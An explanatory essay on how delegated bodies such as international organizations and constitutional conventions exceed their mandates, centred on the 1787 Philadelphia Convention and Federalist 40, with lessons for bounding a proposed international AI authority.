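# How delegated bodies exceed their mandates when institutions are founded, and how an AI authority's mandate could be bounded

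## What a mandate is and the ways a body can exceed one

A mandate is the task, powers and limits that a body receives from those who set it up. Legislatures write mandates for regulators, governments write them for international organizations, and states or voters write them for constitutional conventions. Sometimes a body does more than its founders asked. Its defenders cite necessity or a phrase in the founding text, and its critics answer that nobody agreed to this. The United States Constitution, the legal order of the European Union (EU) and the emergency practice of the World Health Organization (WHO) all took shape amid such disputes. A similar dispute could easily arise over an AI authority, a proposed international body with power to set, check or enforce limits on the development of artificial intelligence, because its founders would have to fix its powers before they knew what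 the technology could do.

States can in principle act on any subject, but the International Court of Justice (1996), the highest court of the United Nations, reasoned that international organizations hold only the powers that their member states entrust to them for the sake of some common interest. The court called this the "principle of speciality" and applied it in declining the WHO's request for an opinion on the legality of using nuclear weapons. Lawyers call an act outside the entrusted powers ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". The WHO's assembly had followed the correct procedure in sending its question, but a properly conducted vote can still concern something outside the mandate.

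### Why states and voters hand over a task

Political scientists analyse mandates using two terms from economics: the principal, who hands over a task, and the agent, who carries it out for the principal. *Delegation under anarchy*, the opening chapter of a book on international organizations, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that is limited in time or scope and that the principal can revoke. A principal must be able to grant the authority as well as revoke it, so the US Congress is not the president's principal merely because it can remove a president by impeachment. But if Congress authorizes the president to design environmental regulations and can later withdraw that permission, it is the president's principal for that task.

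*Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022), a study of 41 regional organizations, collects the usual reasons for delegating authority: the agent has expertise, time and resources that the principals lack, eases decisions among many parties, makes the principals' promises more credible, or shifts policy in a direction they favour. A permanent staff can also respond while events unfold, whereas a conference of governments has to convene first.

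Delegation can make a government's promises more credible. A government that promises stable prices may find reasons to break the promise before an election, and everyone who signs a long contract knows it. If an independent central bank makes the decision, the government's temptation matters less and people believe the promise sooner. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes the European Central Bank (ECB) as starting with great independence inside a narrow mandate centred on stable prices.

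The reason for delegating ought to shape the mandate. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and found that constraints on the European Commission, the EU's executive, were generally more associated with delegation for credibility than for expertise. One would expect the opposite, because principals who want credibility need an agent they cannot easily overrule, while those who want expertise want one that stays close to their wishes. An agent's independence therefore seems compatible with a tightly drafted mandate, at least on paper.

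### Why every mandate is incomplete

No drafter can list every situation that an agent will meet. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, and Lenz and colleagues hold that founding treaties are always incomplete. Drafters can choose how to deal with the gaps. A discretion-based mandate gives the agent a goal and lets it pick the means, while a rule-based mandate tells it how to proceed. In a military example from Hawkins and colleagues, a commander may order a lieutenant to take a hill, or to take it by frontal assault at noon.

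Founders also choose whether an organization's purpose is closed or open-ended. The European Space Agency's founding text limits it to cooperation in space research and technology for peaceful purposes. The treaty of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, aims at an "ever closer union" of peoples, with no stated end point. Lenz and colleagues argue that all organizations come under pressure to take on related problems, but only those with open-ended purposes can do so without renegotiating the mandate. Mercosur has reformed its institutions eight times since 1991. The North American Free Trade Agreement, which dates from the same years and had a closed purpose, was reformed once, with marginal changes.

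An organization's practice can change even when its treaty does not, so the treaty alone is not enough to establish what the organization does. *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* reports that many formal agreements remained stable over decades, while the tasks, scope and resources of every organization in its sample changed considerably.

An incomplete mandate has different consequences for temporary and permanent bodies. A founding convention is a temporary body that drafts the founding document of a new institution and then dissolves. Its principals control it at the start, when they write its instructions, and at the end, when they grant or refuse ratification, the formal approval that a draft or treaty needs before it binds those it concerns. In between they have little control over the delegates, and afterwards they cannot discipline the convention because it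 no longer exists.

A lasting organization, by contrast, has to interpret its mandate whenever something happens that the text does not cover, and it may do so for decades. Its principals can correct it through budgets, appointments and new instructions, but they have to notice the error first, and an interpretation that nobody contests for ten years is hard to reverse.

### Five ways of going too far

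1. Drafting more than the principals asked for. The Philadelphia Convention of 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, and wrote a new constitution to replace them.

2. Changing the rule by which the draft takes effect. This is the graver fault in a convention, because ratification is the check that remains once instructions have failed, and principals can vote down an unwanted draft only while the old voting rule holds. The Philadelphia delegates declared the approval of nine states sufficient, where the Articles required all thirteen.

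3. Reading implied powers into a text. Implied powers are powers that a treaty does not contain in words but that its interpreters hold to be necessary for the tasks it assigns. In the International Court of Justice's *Reparation of Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges held that the UN could claim compensation from a state for harm to UN staff, although its Charter nowhere mentions such a power. Courts accept this kind of reasoning, and an organization could hardly work without it. The excess begins when "necessary" comes to mean "useful".

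4. Ruling on one's own limits. German lawyers call this power Kompetenz-Kompetenz, which Halberstam and Mollers (2009) gloss as a licence to determine one's own powers. The European Court of Justice treats itself as the final judge of how far EU powers reach, its own included, and Germany's constitutional court disagrees. A body in this position can commit any of the other excesses and then find that it has committed none.

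5. Acting first in an emergency and obtaining authority later. During the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003 the WHO issued travel warnings without prior authorization, and its member states afterwards made many of the new powers permanent.

In *The Convention Method for Proposing Amendments*, the constitutional lawyer Rappaport defines a runaway convention as one that exceeds the limits in its call or departs from the prescribed method of ratification. When lasting organizations exceed their mandates, the common term is mission creep, the gradual growth of activities beyond the original mandate without formal amendment.

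Kreuder-Sonnen objects that mission creep describes only part of what happens. Creep happens in small steps that member states can hardly tell from ordinary work. In a crisis, an organization may instead expand abruptly and in full view, which he calls an "authority leap". The UN Security Council did this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it began to make general law for the whole world. The distinction matters when drafting a mandate, because better reporting may expose creep but does nothing about a leap that everyone can already see.

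### Discretion, slack and growth that the principals wanted

An agent can decide things on its own without exceeding its mandate. The lieutenant who chooses to approach the hill from the east is deciding something the order left open. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, autonomy and agency slack. Discretion is the room for independent action that the principal deliberately grants. Autonomy is the room that remains after the principal has set up its controls. Agency slack is independent action that the principal did not want. It takes two forms, shirking, in which the agent does too little, and slippage, in which it shifts policy toward its own preferences. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular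 results.

Slack is judged by what the principals wanted and ultra vires action by what the law allows, so either can occur without the other. An agent that shirks may break no rule, and an agent can exceed its legal powers with its principals' approval. During the euro crisis, the ECB took on the role of lender of last resort to governments, which on Kreuder-Sonnen's reading the EU treaties had rather explicitly denied it. Most eurozone governments, including Germany's, supported the bank behind the scenes.

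The International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows the same thing over a longer period. *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira, 2004) traces the policy conditions that the Fund attaches to its loans. The founding Articles of 1944 did not provide for conditions; the Fund developed them in practice during the 1950s. Its 1954 agreement with Peru was two pages long and had no formal performance criteria. Its 1993 agreement with Peru was thirteen pages long and included trade liberalization, privatization and changes to labour law. Across all programmes, the average number of conditions on the structure of the borrower's economy rose from 2 in 1987 to 16 in 1997.

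Babb and Buira attribute the early growth largely to bureaucratic routine. They hold the US Treasury chiefly responsible for the later growth, which they prefer to call "mission push". If they are right, giving the Fund's strongest member more control would have made matters worse.

A body's principals seldom all want the same thing. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) counts the 2011 admission of Palestine to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, as slippage. The United States opposed the admission, but Russia and the African and Arab states supported it, so it could equally be described as a powerful member losing a vote. Before calling an act slack, one has to establish whose wishes count and which voting rule combines them into the wishes of the whole.

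Slack is also hard to observe. Heldt and colleagues inferred it from whether principals hired an outside evaluator, created a monitoring committee, cut the budget or reduced the staff. The measure is rough, since governments also cut budgets for unrelated reasons and some slack goes unpunished. Across sixteen UN institutions, a vague mandate was associated with slack only when combined with staffing rules that favoured the organization and wide delegation inside it. Another route to slack involved no vague mandate, just favourable staffing rules and easy access for outside groups. On this evidence, a mandate's wording matters, but less than who controls hiring.

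### The trade-off, and four questions

Tight limits reduce the room for abuse, but they also make it harder to respond to unforeseen events. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) argue in *A Theory of International Organization* that an incomplete contract for broad governance can adapt to such events far better than one that specifies what to do in all circumstances. But an incomplete contract is also ambiguous, so members cannot easily tell whether a partner is cooperating or pretending to. They need common norms to settle the doubt, and states with little in common lack those norms.

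A tightly drafted mandate can become outdated. A compute threshold, for example, is a limit or duty that applies once the training of an AI model uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). It leaves an AI authority almost nothing to interpret, but it becomes outdated when developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Doubt about whether limits will hold can even prevent delegation. American states have never managed to trigger a convention for amending the Constitution, and Rappaport thinks the main reason is that their legislatures fear a runaway convention, one that ignores the limits set for it.

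The trade-off may be less strict than it looks. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an agent with wide discretion under strong supervision can have less autonomy than one with detailed rules and weak supervision. A drafter can therefore adjust both the wording of a mandate and the controls on the body that holds it. Only the record of actual bodies can show how far strong controls make up for loose wording.

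For any such body, there are four things to ask.

A body's instructions, stated purposes and any later amendments define its mandate, but people may still dispute what it authorized long afterwards. The Independence Institute, for example, still maintains that all but a few of the delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention stayed within their authority.

According to Riedl's *National Limits, European Claims* (2025), the central question in the long dispute over EU powers is who decides whether a body has exceeded its mandate. For constitutional conventions, that question may have no answer. Rappaport considers the products of a runaway convention void, but concedes that it is unclear whether the Supreme Court or Congress would have the final say. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Likely Could Not Control Constitutional Convention on Balanced Budget Amendment* warns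 that no other body has clear authority over a convention.

Principals can by definition take authority back. But reforming an international organization usually requires every member government to agree and then win approval at home, so a single satisfied member can keep a body's excess of its mandate in place.

A body can act faster than its principals can set rules for it. The IMF was setting loan conditions in the 1950s, but the amendment that gave them a legal basis came in 1969, and the first published guidelines on their use about ten years after that. Drafters can narrow this gap with opt-out rules and sunset clauses. Under an opt-out rule, a change binds every member that does not reject it by a deadline, so slow governments no longer hold up the rest. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the principals agree to renew it.

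## Judging whether a founding convention exceeded its instructions: Philadelphia, 1787

The Philadelphia Convention began work on 25 May 1787 and sent Congress a finished constitution on 17 September. The United States was then a league of thirteen states under the Articles of Confederation, and each state had one vote in Congress. Opponents of the constitution charged that the convention had exceeded its powers, and lawyers and historians still argue about it. The charge contains three claims that have to be judged separately: that the convention had no power to propose a new constitution, that some delegates broke the commissions their own states gave them, and that the convention had no right to change the rule for ratifying its draft. The evidence for the last claim is much stronger than for the other two.

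### The documents

Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation made the union "perpetual" and required Congress to agree to any change to the Articles and every state legislature to then confirm it. One state could therefore block the other twelve, as Rhode Island did when it refused the import duty Congress proposed in 1781. The article did not mention conventions.

In September 1786 commissioners from five states met at Annapolis, Maryland, to discuss trade. Because so few states had sent anyone, they left trade aside and recommended a larger convention in Philadelphia the following May. Their report, reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention*, proposed that the new convention devise whatever provisions seemed necessary to make the federal constitution "adequate to the exigencies of the Union". The act it reported to Congress would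 take effect once Congress had agreed to it and "the Legislatures of every State" had confirmed it. The proposal left the convention's subject open but kept the procedure of Article XIII. The commissioners knew that they were exceeding their own instructions, and they asked for "an indulgent construction" if they seemed to have done so.

Congress was slow to respond. *Introduction to the Actions of the States in Calling for a Convention* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024) reports that Massachusetts and some other delegations blocked approval in the autumn, arguing that amendments should originate in Congress. On 21 February 1787 Congress considered a committee report that recommended the Philadelphia meeting to the states without limiting its subject. New York's delegates moved to substitute a convention "for the purpose of revising the Articles". They lost by four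 states to three, with two divided.

Massachusetts then offered the text that Congress adopted. It gave the "opinion of Congress" that a convention was "expedient", "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". The delegates were to report alterations "therein" to Congress and the legislatures, and the changes would take effect once Congress agreed to them and the states confirmed them. New York's motion, which Congress had rejected, was also limited, but its purpose clause was less strict and did not include the words "sole and express".

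Each state also gave its delegates a commission, the document that set their powers. Seven states acted before Congress and five acted after. The table runs from the widest commission to the narrowest. Its wording comes from the credentials in Tansill's *Documents Illustrative of the Formation of the Union of the American States*, and most of its dates come from the Wisconsin editors.

| Breadth | State | Date of the act | Before or after Congress's resolution | Task and limits |
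|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | New Jersey | 24 November 1786 | Before | Consider the Union "as to trade and other important objects"; no approval clause |
| Broad | North Carolina | 6 January 1787 | Before | Remove "the defects of our Fœderal Union"; report to its own Assembly |
| Broad | Virginia | 23 November 1786 | Before | All alterations and provisions needed to make the federal constitution adequate; approval by Congress and the states |
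| Broad | Pennsylvania | 30 December 1786 | Before | As Virginia |
| Broad | Georgia | 10 February 1787 | Before | As Virginia |
| Broad | Maryland | 26 May 1787 | After | As Virginia, with a report to its own Assembly |
| Broad, with some doubt | South Carolina | 8 March 1787 | After | Provide for the "future good Government" of the states; approval by Congress and the states |
| Broad, with a condition | New Hampshire | 17 January 1787; new act 27 June | Before | Attend only if Congress approved of the convention; no such condition in the June act |
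| Broad, with one exclusion | Delaware | 3 February 1787 | Before | As Virginia, but no change to the rule of one vote per state in Congress |
| Disputed | Connecticut | 17 May 1787 | After | Recites Congress's purpose, then allows such alterations "as they shall think proper" |
| Narrow | New York | 28 February 1787 | After | "Sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles |
| Narrow | Massachusetts | 7–9 March 1787 | After | As New York, with further limits from its Senate |
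| None | Rhode Island | | | Refused to send delegates |

Three of these entries are debatable. CSAC's teaching guide, *Delegate Instructions to the Federal Convention*, classes Connecticut as narrow because its act repeats Congress's phrase, but the sentence that empowers the delegates is much broader. CSAC also describes South Carolina's act as calling for a revision of the Articles, while the governor's commissions refer to the federal constitution. CSAC's *Massachusetts, 7–9 March 1787* (2024) shows that the state's Senate told the delegates not to change the annual election and recall of members of Congress. The governor's commission omits this, so the instruction's force is uncertain.

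### Could the convention propose a new constitution?

Nine commissions, or ten with Connecticut's, were broad enough to let delegates propose a new constitution, provided that "federal constitution" meant the whole system of government. Robert Natelson, a constitutional lawyer who writes for the Independence Institute, argues in *Was the Constitutional Convention a “Runaway?”* that it did. He cites eighteenth-century dictionaries and compares the usage to the modern phrase "the British constitution". On this reading, Georgia's delegates, for example, could recommend any change that would make the political system adequate.

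The drafting of the resolution provides some evidence against him. According to CSAC's *Confederation Congress Calls the Constitutional Convention, 21 February 1787* (2024), Nathan Dane of Massachusetts wrote "the federal Constitution" in his manuscript where the official journal has "the Articles of Confederation", so at least one drafter used the two names for the same thing. Delaware's legislature forbade any change to one sentence of the fifth Article, which suggests that it expected the delegates to work on the text of the Articles.

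Even the narrower meaning would not settle the matter, because neither Congress nor any state limited how many alterations the delegates could propose. Michael Farris, a constitutional lawyer, makes this point in *Was the Constitution Illegally Adopted?* (2011). He adds that legislatures often rename a law when they revise it, and that parts of the Articles survive in the Constitution, including the country's name and the rule that a state must treat newcomers from other states as citizens. These examples are better evidence that wording survived than that the structure of government did. The Constitution created an executive, a system of courts and a Congress with general power to tax individuals, and most readers would call that a replacement.

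A simpler and stronger argument is that the convention could not enact anything. Natelson quotes a delegate's remark that it could "propose any thing", and Congress and the states remained free to ignore its proposals. A recommendation that goes beyond its instructions takes no legal right away from the people who asked for it.

A convention's proposal can still harm the states that sent delegates. The states received only one draft, which they could accept or reject in a single vote. A legislature that had wanted a stronger Congress under the Articles of Confederation had no such text to vote for. This is a good reason for principals to write careful instructions, but it does not make the proposal void. The convention could propose a new constitution under the delegates' commissions, but not under Congress's resolution, if that resolution bound anyone.

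### Did individual delegates break their commissions?

Natelson counts 55 delegates who attended, of whom 48 had authority to go beyond amending the Articles. The other seven came from New York and Massachusetts. Robert Yates and John Lansing of New York concluded that the convention had exceeded their authority and went home. Caleb Strong of Massachusetts left because his wife was ill, and Elbridge Gerry, also of Massachusetts, refused to sign. The remaining three, Nathaniel Gorham and Rufus King of Massachusetts and Alexander Hamilton of New York, signed. Natelson excuses Hamilton, arguing that his power to represent New York ended when most of its delegation left, so he signed as a private person.

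The count treats Delaware's delegates leniently. All five signed a draft that gave states seats in the House according to population, although their commission told them to preserve one vote per state. Natelson answers that the limit may not have applied to a new Congress of two houses, since the states had equal votes in the Senate. That is possible, but the commission forbade alterations that "extend to" the old rule, and it is hard to see how a lower house with unequal delegations would not be one. Concordia University Irvine credits George Read, one of the five signers, with having the restriction written into the commission.

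If Delaware's delegates are counted, seven or eight of the 39 signers broke their commissions, and the Delaware delegates did so on the one point their legislature had reserved. But a delegate's breach is a matter between him and the state that sent him, and Delaware did not complain. It was the first state to ratify, by a unanimous vote of its convention.

### Was the new rule of ratification lawful?

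Article VII of the draft provided that ratification by conventions in nine states would establish the Constitution "between the States so ratifying the Same". Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation required Congress to agree to any change and the legislatures of all thirteen states to confirm it, and the draft removed each of these requirements. The breadth of the states' commissions does not excuse this, because nine of the twelve, including Virginia's, provided for Congress to agree to the act before the states confirmed it. The commissions were slightly less strict than Article XIII about confirmation by the states. Virginia wrote "the several States" where the Annapolis commissioners had written "the Legislatures of every State", and none of the credentials in Tansill's collection uses the older phrase. A sympathetic reader could take "the several States" to include conventions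 of the people, but it is much harder to take it to mean only nine states.

Farris's defence, the most ingenious, treats ratification as two steps. Congress sent the draft to the state legislatures, which were to call conventions "in conformity to the resolves" of the Philadelphia delegates, and those resolves included the nine-state rule. Farris argues that every legislature that called a convention therefore approved the new procedure, and that if all thirteen did so, they satisfied Article XIII before anyone voted on the Constitution itself. Eleven states plainly called conventions that ratified. North Carolina's legislature also called a convention, which put the question off by 183 votes to 83. Rhode Island's legislature submitted the Constitution to town meetings, where voters rejected it in March 1788 by 2,708 to 237, though most of its supporters stayed away.

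Farris's argument is weak for the other states and fails for Rhode Island. A legislature that calls a meeting to consider a proposal has not agreed that the proposal may go into effect if the meeting rejects it. Rhode Island did not call the kind of convention that the resolves described, so its vote is poor evidence that it accepted them. The argument also requires Congress to have agreed to the change of procedure, but its unanimous resolution of 28 September 1787 contains no words of approval. It directed that the report "be transmitted to the several legislatures".

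Natelson instead argues, in the Independence Institute's *The Constitutional Convention Did Not Exceed Its Power*, that the Articles were a treaty among sovereign states, comparable to the treaty behind NATO, and that its members could always negotiate with one another outside it. The states could negotiate, but they had also promised one another a perpetual union that only unanimous consent could alter. Article VII of the Constitution bound only the states that ratified, so the Constitution was not forced on Rhode Island. But the ratifying states ended the old union without Rhode Island's consent, which the unanimity rule was meant to prevent.

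Natelson also writes that the delegates chose nine because any nine states would contain a majority of American citizens. The first allocation of House seats narrowly supports this: without Virginia, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and New York, the other nine states had 33 of the 65 seats. But each convention decided by majority vote, so narrow majorities in those nine states could have established the Constitution with the support of little more than a quarter of the population that the 65 seats represented. Requiring nine states was a reasonable political safeguard, but it does not answer the legal objection.

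### Madison's defence in Federalist 40

James Madison, a leading organizer of the convention, answered the charge that it had exceeded its instructions. His reply, *The Federalist 40*, appeared on 18 January 1788 in a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the Constitution.

1. The delegates' commissions determine the convention's powers. All of them refer either to the Annapolis report or to the resolution of Congress, so it is enough to examine those two texts.
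2. Together the two texts set an end, a firm national government adequate to the needs of the Union, and a means, alterations and further provisions in the Articles.
3. An interpreter should give every part of a text some meaning. Where the parts conflict, the less important must yield to the more important, and the means must yield to the end.
4. If an adequate government was impossible within the Articles, the delegates were therefore right to sacrifice the Articles.
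5. There may be no conflict at all. The delegates could change the title, alter old articles and add new ones. Critics who say that they went too far ought to mark the boundary between an alteration and a "transmutation of the government". The Constitution expands principles already present in the Articles, under which Congress could, for example, already act directly on individuals in cases of piracy.
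6. The convention did depart from its commission in one respect, because it asked for the approval of the people in nine states instead of all the legislatures. Critics have hardly pressed this objection, since it would be absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve.
7. The convention's powers were in any case only advisory. Its draft was worth no more than the paper it was written on until the people approved it.
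8. In a crisis, forms should give way to substance, as they had when Americans formed irregular committees against Britain. The people's approval would "blot out all antecedent errors and irregularities".
9. Even if the delegates had neither authority nor excuse, the country should judge their advice by whether it was good.

The opening step is convenient for Madison because it lets him pass over Delaware's exclusion and the Massachusetts Senate's limits. His phrase "firm national government" comes from the preamble of Congress's resolution, where it describes what a convention might achieve, but the narrow purpose is in the operative sentence.

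The rule that means yield to ends matters more. Lawyers do read texts this way, but somebody has to judge whether the stated means are inadequate, and Madison gives that judgment to the convention. A body with that power can discard any limit on how it works by finding that the limit stands in the way of its purpose. Madison claims this power to rule on one's own limits for a body that met only once and whose principals could not inspect its reasoning until it had finished.

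Madison's challenge to mark the boundary between alteration and replacement is fair, and nobody has answered it well. His argument that the convention was only advisory also holds for the content of the draft. But the draft also set the rule for its own adoption, under which ratification by nine states was enough, and that went beyond advice.

Madison offers no legal defence for departing from the unanimity rule. He points out that opponents seldom raised the objection and that Rhode Island, with about a sixtieth of the population, had frustrated the other twelve states before. Rhode Island's obstruction was an excellent reason to want a different rule, but most principals who bind themselves to unanimity will at some point have such a reason.

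### The modern dispute: who called the convention?

In 2011 Farris wrote that Congress had called the convention, and he relied on its supposed approval of the result. He later argued in *The Constitution Was Not the Product of a Runaway Convention*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, that the states had called it. Arms and the Law's *Interesting research on the Constitutional Convention* (2017) summarizes his thesis that the framers regarded the states' own calls as decisive and that only a few of those calls were limited. Natelson likewise argues that Virginia called the convention when it invited the other states, that each state set the powers of its own delegates, and that Congress's resolution was an opinion without legal force.

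A good deal of evidence supports them. Seven states had appointed delegates before Congress acted, and Article XIII gave Congress no power to call or restrict a convention. Madison recorded in his notes of the debate, printed in *Elliot's Debates, Volume 5*, that Congress meant to sanction the appointments already made as well as to recommend new ones. The convention's journal, printed in Farrand's *The Records of the Federal Convention of 1787*, opens with the delegates appearing "in virtue of appointments from their respective States". Natelson adds that New York and Massachusetts had no reason to press for a limit unless the commissions already issued allowed more than amendments.

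But the resolution mattered to several states. New Hampshire made its delegates' attendance depend on Congress's approval, and New York, Massachusetts and Connecticut copied the resolution's language into their acts. Madison relied on it in *The Federalist 40*, which he would hardly have done if everyone had regarded it as a mere suggestion. Even George Washington, who favoured the convention, privately doubted that it was strictly legal and thought that a recommendation from Congress might give it "a coloring". John Jay, another advocate of stronger government, doubted that state legislatures had any power to alter constitutions. Neither possible principal, Congress or the state legislatures, had clear authority to call the convention.

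The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Neal Katyal argue in *Our Unconventional Founding* (1995) that the Federalists, the Constitution's supporters, knowingly broke Article XIII and then earned their authority by winning over one existing institution after another. Michael Klarman (2011), a legal historian at Harvard, likewise describes the convention as a "technically illegal proceeding" to which Washington's presence lent legitimacy. In *The Constitution As a Coup Against Public Opinion* (2019) he argues that the delegates wrote a plan far more national, and less responsive to popular opinion, than most Americans probably expected or wanted.

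Separating the three claims resolves much of the disagreement. Farris and Natelson are persuasive about the power to propose and about most of the delegates. They are least persuasive about the nine-state rule, because even if Virginia called the convention, its own act required the agreement of Congress. Ackerman, Katyal and Klarman have the better case on procedure, and their case does not depend on who called the convention.

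Several of the disputants also have a stake in whether a new convention is called today. Farris co-founded the Convention of States Project, which campaigns for a convention to propose constitutional amendments, and Natelson has long argued for such a convention. Their opponents include *The New American*, a magazine of the John Birch Society, a right-wing group that campaigns against the idea. *Dissecting Deception*, the magazine's reply to Farris, asserts that the commissions largely limited delegates to revising the Articles. For most of the twelve states, that is true only if "federal constitution" meant the Articles and nothing more.

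### Why the convention succeeded

A convention that exceeds its instructions normally risks the recall of its delegates, protest from its own members, or rejection of its final proposal. None of these stopped the delegates in 1787.

The delegates met in secret. The Quill Project's *Grand Convention at Philadelphia, May to September, 1787* (2021), an edition of the records, notes that Washington, who presided, cautioned them about secrecy. At the close they left their journal with him, to await the orders of a Congress under the new constitution. State legislatures could revise their instructions when they knew what was happening, as Massachusetts did when it replaced its first set within two weeks, but during the summer they had nothing to react to. Klarman observes that Madison arrived with a plan for reform, the Virginia Plan, which quickly became the basis of discussion. The convention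 therefore departed from the Articles at the beginning, and the legislatures learned of it about four months later.

The people most likely to object were mostly absent. According to the Wisconsin editors, the states chose 74 delegates, of whom 14 resigned or refused to serve and 5 never attended. Patrick Henry, later the leading opponent of ratification in Virginia, declined to serve. Rhode Island, which insisted on Article XIII, sent nobody. When Yates and Lansing left in July, New York lost its vote, and the convention lost two members who might have argued for their instructions to the end. Natelson thinks they acted properly, and he may be right, but by obeying their commissions they made it easier for the other delegates to ignore the limits.

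Congress then took eleven days to decide what to do with a draft that would abolish it. Its resolution sent the text to the states without endorsing the Constitution or objecting that the delegates had exceeded their purpose. Members who disliked the draft could therefore vote to forward it, while its supporters got the word "unanimously" into the resolution. Natelson (2022) reports in *Defending the Constitution* that Abraham Clark, a member of Congress, took the transmission as a sign of approval. The resolution's wording does not settle whether he was right, and that ambiguity helped the Federalists.

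Finally, ratification went to conventions that voters elected for the purpose, bypassing the state legislatures, which stood to lose power under the Constitution. The legal blog Balkinization (2017) quotes Klarman's judgment that most Federalists did not want "a genuine national debate on the merits". The nine-state rule put further pressure on the states that hesitated. By 26 July 1788 eleven had ratified, and the new government began work on 4 March 1789. The old union had by then ceased to function, so North Carolina and Rhode Island could only join the new one or remain outside. North Carolina ratified in November 1789. Rhode Island followed in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

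### Does ratification cure the excess?

In the law of agency, ratification is a principal's approval of an act that its agent had no power to perform. The act then counts as if the principal had authorized it from the start. The principal must know what it is approving, be free to refuse, and have had the power to authorize the act in the first place.

The content of the draft passes this test fairly well. The states published the text, and voters elected delegates to judge it. States could refuse, as North Carolina and Rhode Island showed. Klarman himself calls the process "reasonably democratic", though he considers it less participatory than the ordinary politics of many states. Approval came from conventions rather than from the legislatures that had issued the commissions, which is a possible objection. But the legislatures called the conventions, and both Jay and Rhode Island's legislature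 had maintained before Philadelphia that only the people had authority over constitutions. Chief Justice John Marshall later took a similar view in *McCulloch v. Maryland*, which Steilen quotes in a study of constitutional conventions, writing that the people could act "safely, effectively, and wisely" on such a subject only in convention. If the Philadelphia delegates went too far when they wrote a new constitution, the approval of a state's people cured that excess for that state.

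The change to the ratification rule is different, because the states that approved it lacked the power to authorize it. Under Article XIII each state held a veto, and eleven states could give up only their own, not Rhode Island's. A vote held under the new rule also cannot prove that rule valid, since its validity is the point in dispute. Madison's promise that approval would blot out every irregularity depends on the right people having approved by the right count.

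Natelson defends the convention by arguing that the Declaration of Independence presented Americans as "one people", who could withdraw power from Congress and the state legislatures alike. If there was one American people in 1787, no state had a veto over it, and a majority was enough. But the convention proposed ratification by states rather than a national vote, and each state's ratifying convention could bind only its own state. That arrangement fits thirteen peoples better than one. Even if the people of a state could overrule their own legislature, they were still bound by their promises to the other states.

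By the end of May 1790, every state that had held a veto under the Articles had ratified the Constitution. Natelson thinks this should satisfy even those who believe the Articles governed. At best, it is a waiver that took effect only then, more than a year after the new government started. Rhode Island ratified after a threat to its trade, and most contract lawyers would look closely at consent obtained that way.

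No court ever ruled on whether the Philadelphia convention had exceeded its instructions. The Confederation had no court that could have heard the complaint, and the Supreme Court could hardly void the Constitution that created it. Ratification cured the excess in the draft but not the breach of Article XIII. By 1790, though, no one was left to complain of that breach, because all thirteen states had joined the new government and the old Congress, which had helped to organize it, no longer existed.

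## Setting limits on a body that writes a founding document

The delegates at Philadelphia changed the rule for adopting their own draft, and nobody with authority over them could stop them in time. Governments that have convened drafting bodies since then have tried several kinds of limit. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, sorts them by timing. Upstream constraints are limits set before the body starts to deliberate, such as instructions to delegates or a fixed list of subjects. Downstream constraints come from the need for ratification. Drafters who know that a king, a parliament or the voters must approve their text have a reason to leave out provisions that would be rejected.

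The distinction is blurry because whoever convenes a body usually also decides who must ratify its work. Elster, a political theorist, also doubts that upstream constraints hold: "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint." The French assembly of 1789 ignored its members' instructions to vote by estate, with clergy, nobility and commoners as separate blocs, and to give the king an absolute veto. In West Germany in 1949, the Allied occupiers wanted a referendum on the new constitution. The German drafters argued that a campaign would let the Communists spread propaganda, and got ratification by the state legislatures instead.

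His explanation is that a regime calls such an assembly because the regime has failed, so the members see little reason to obey it. Some upstream limits do hold. In 1958 the French parliament's instructions prevented Charles de Gaulle from adopting an American-style presidency, although, according to *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*, he did not want one.

### Can the law bind a convention that the people elected?

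Members of a convention can also deny that anyone had the right to limit them. They draw on the theory of constituent power, the power of a people to make or replace its constitution, as opposed to the powers that a constitution gives to parliaments, courts and presidents. The French pamphleteer Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès gave the theory its classic form in 1789. In this theory, the people stand above the existing constitution, so it cannot limit their power to replace it. A whole people cannot meet and draft a constitution, so it elects an assembly to do so. The assembly therefore holds the people's power, and existing law does not bind it either.

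The argument is persuasive where the old constitution protects the people who benefit from it. In 1841 Rhode Island still had its royal charter, which kept power with wealthy landowners. After trying legal means for years, reformers called their own convention. It claimed the power to replace the government, and for a time the state had two governments. The legislature then called an authorized convention, whose constitution took effect in 1843.

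In Venezuela the same argument helped one party take over the state. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in December 1998 and wanted an assembly to replace the 1961 constitution, which did not provide for one. The Supreme Court ruled in January 1999 that voters could still authorize an assembly by referendum. In April it ordered the deletion of a phrase that described the assembly as an original power, meaning one independent of existing law. Voters approved the assembly later that month, and in July Chávez's supporters won more than nine-tenths of its seats.

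In August the assembly declared its power original anyway, and Chávez told the existing institutions "to subordinate themselves" to it. The assembly set up a commission that could remove judges and stripped Congress of most of its work. The Supreme Court gave way, and its president resigned in protest. Voters approved the new constitution in December. A week later the assembly dismissed Congress and the Supreme Court under transitional rules that it had never put to the voters.

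Partlett (2017) observes in *The American tradition of constituent power* that the attack on the other institutions helped the assembly dominate politics before the referendum. When the ratifying vote took place, few institutions were left that could have contested the text.

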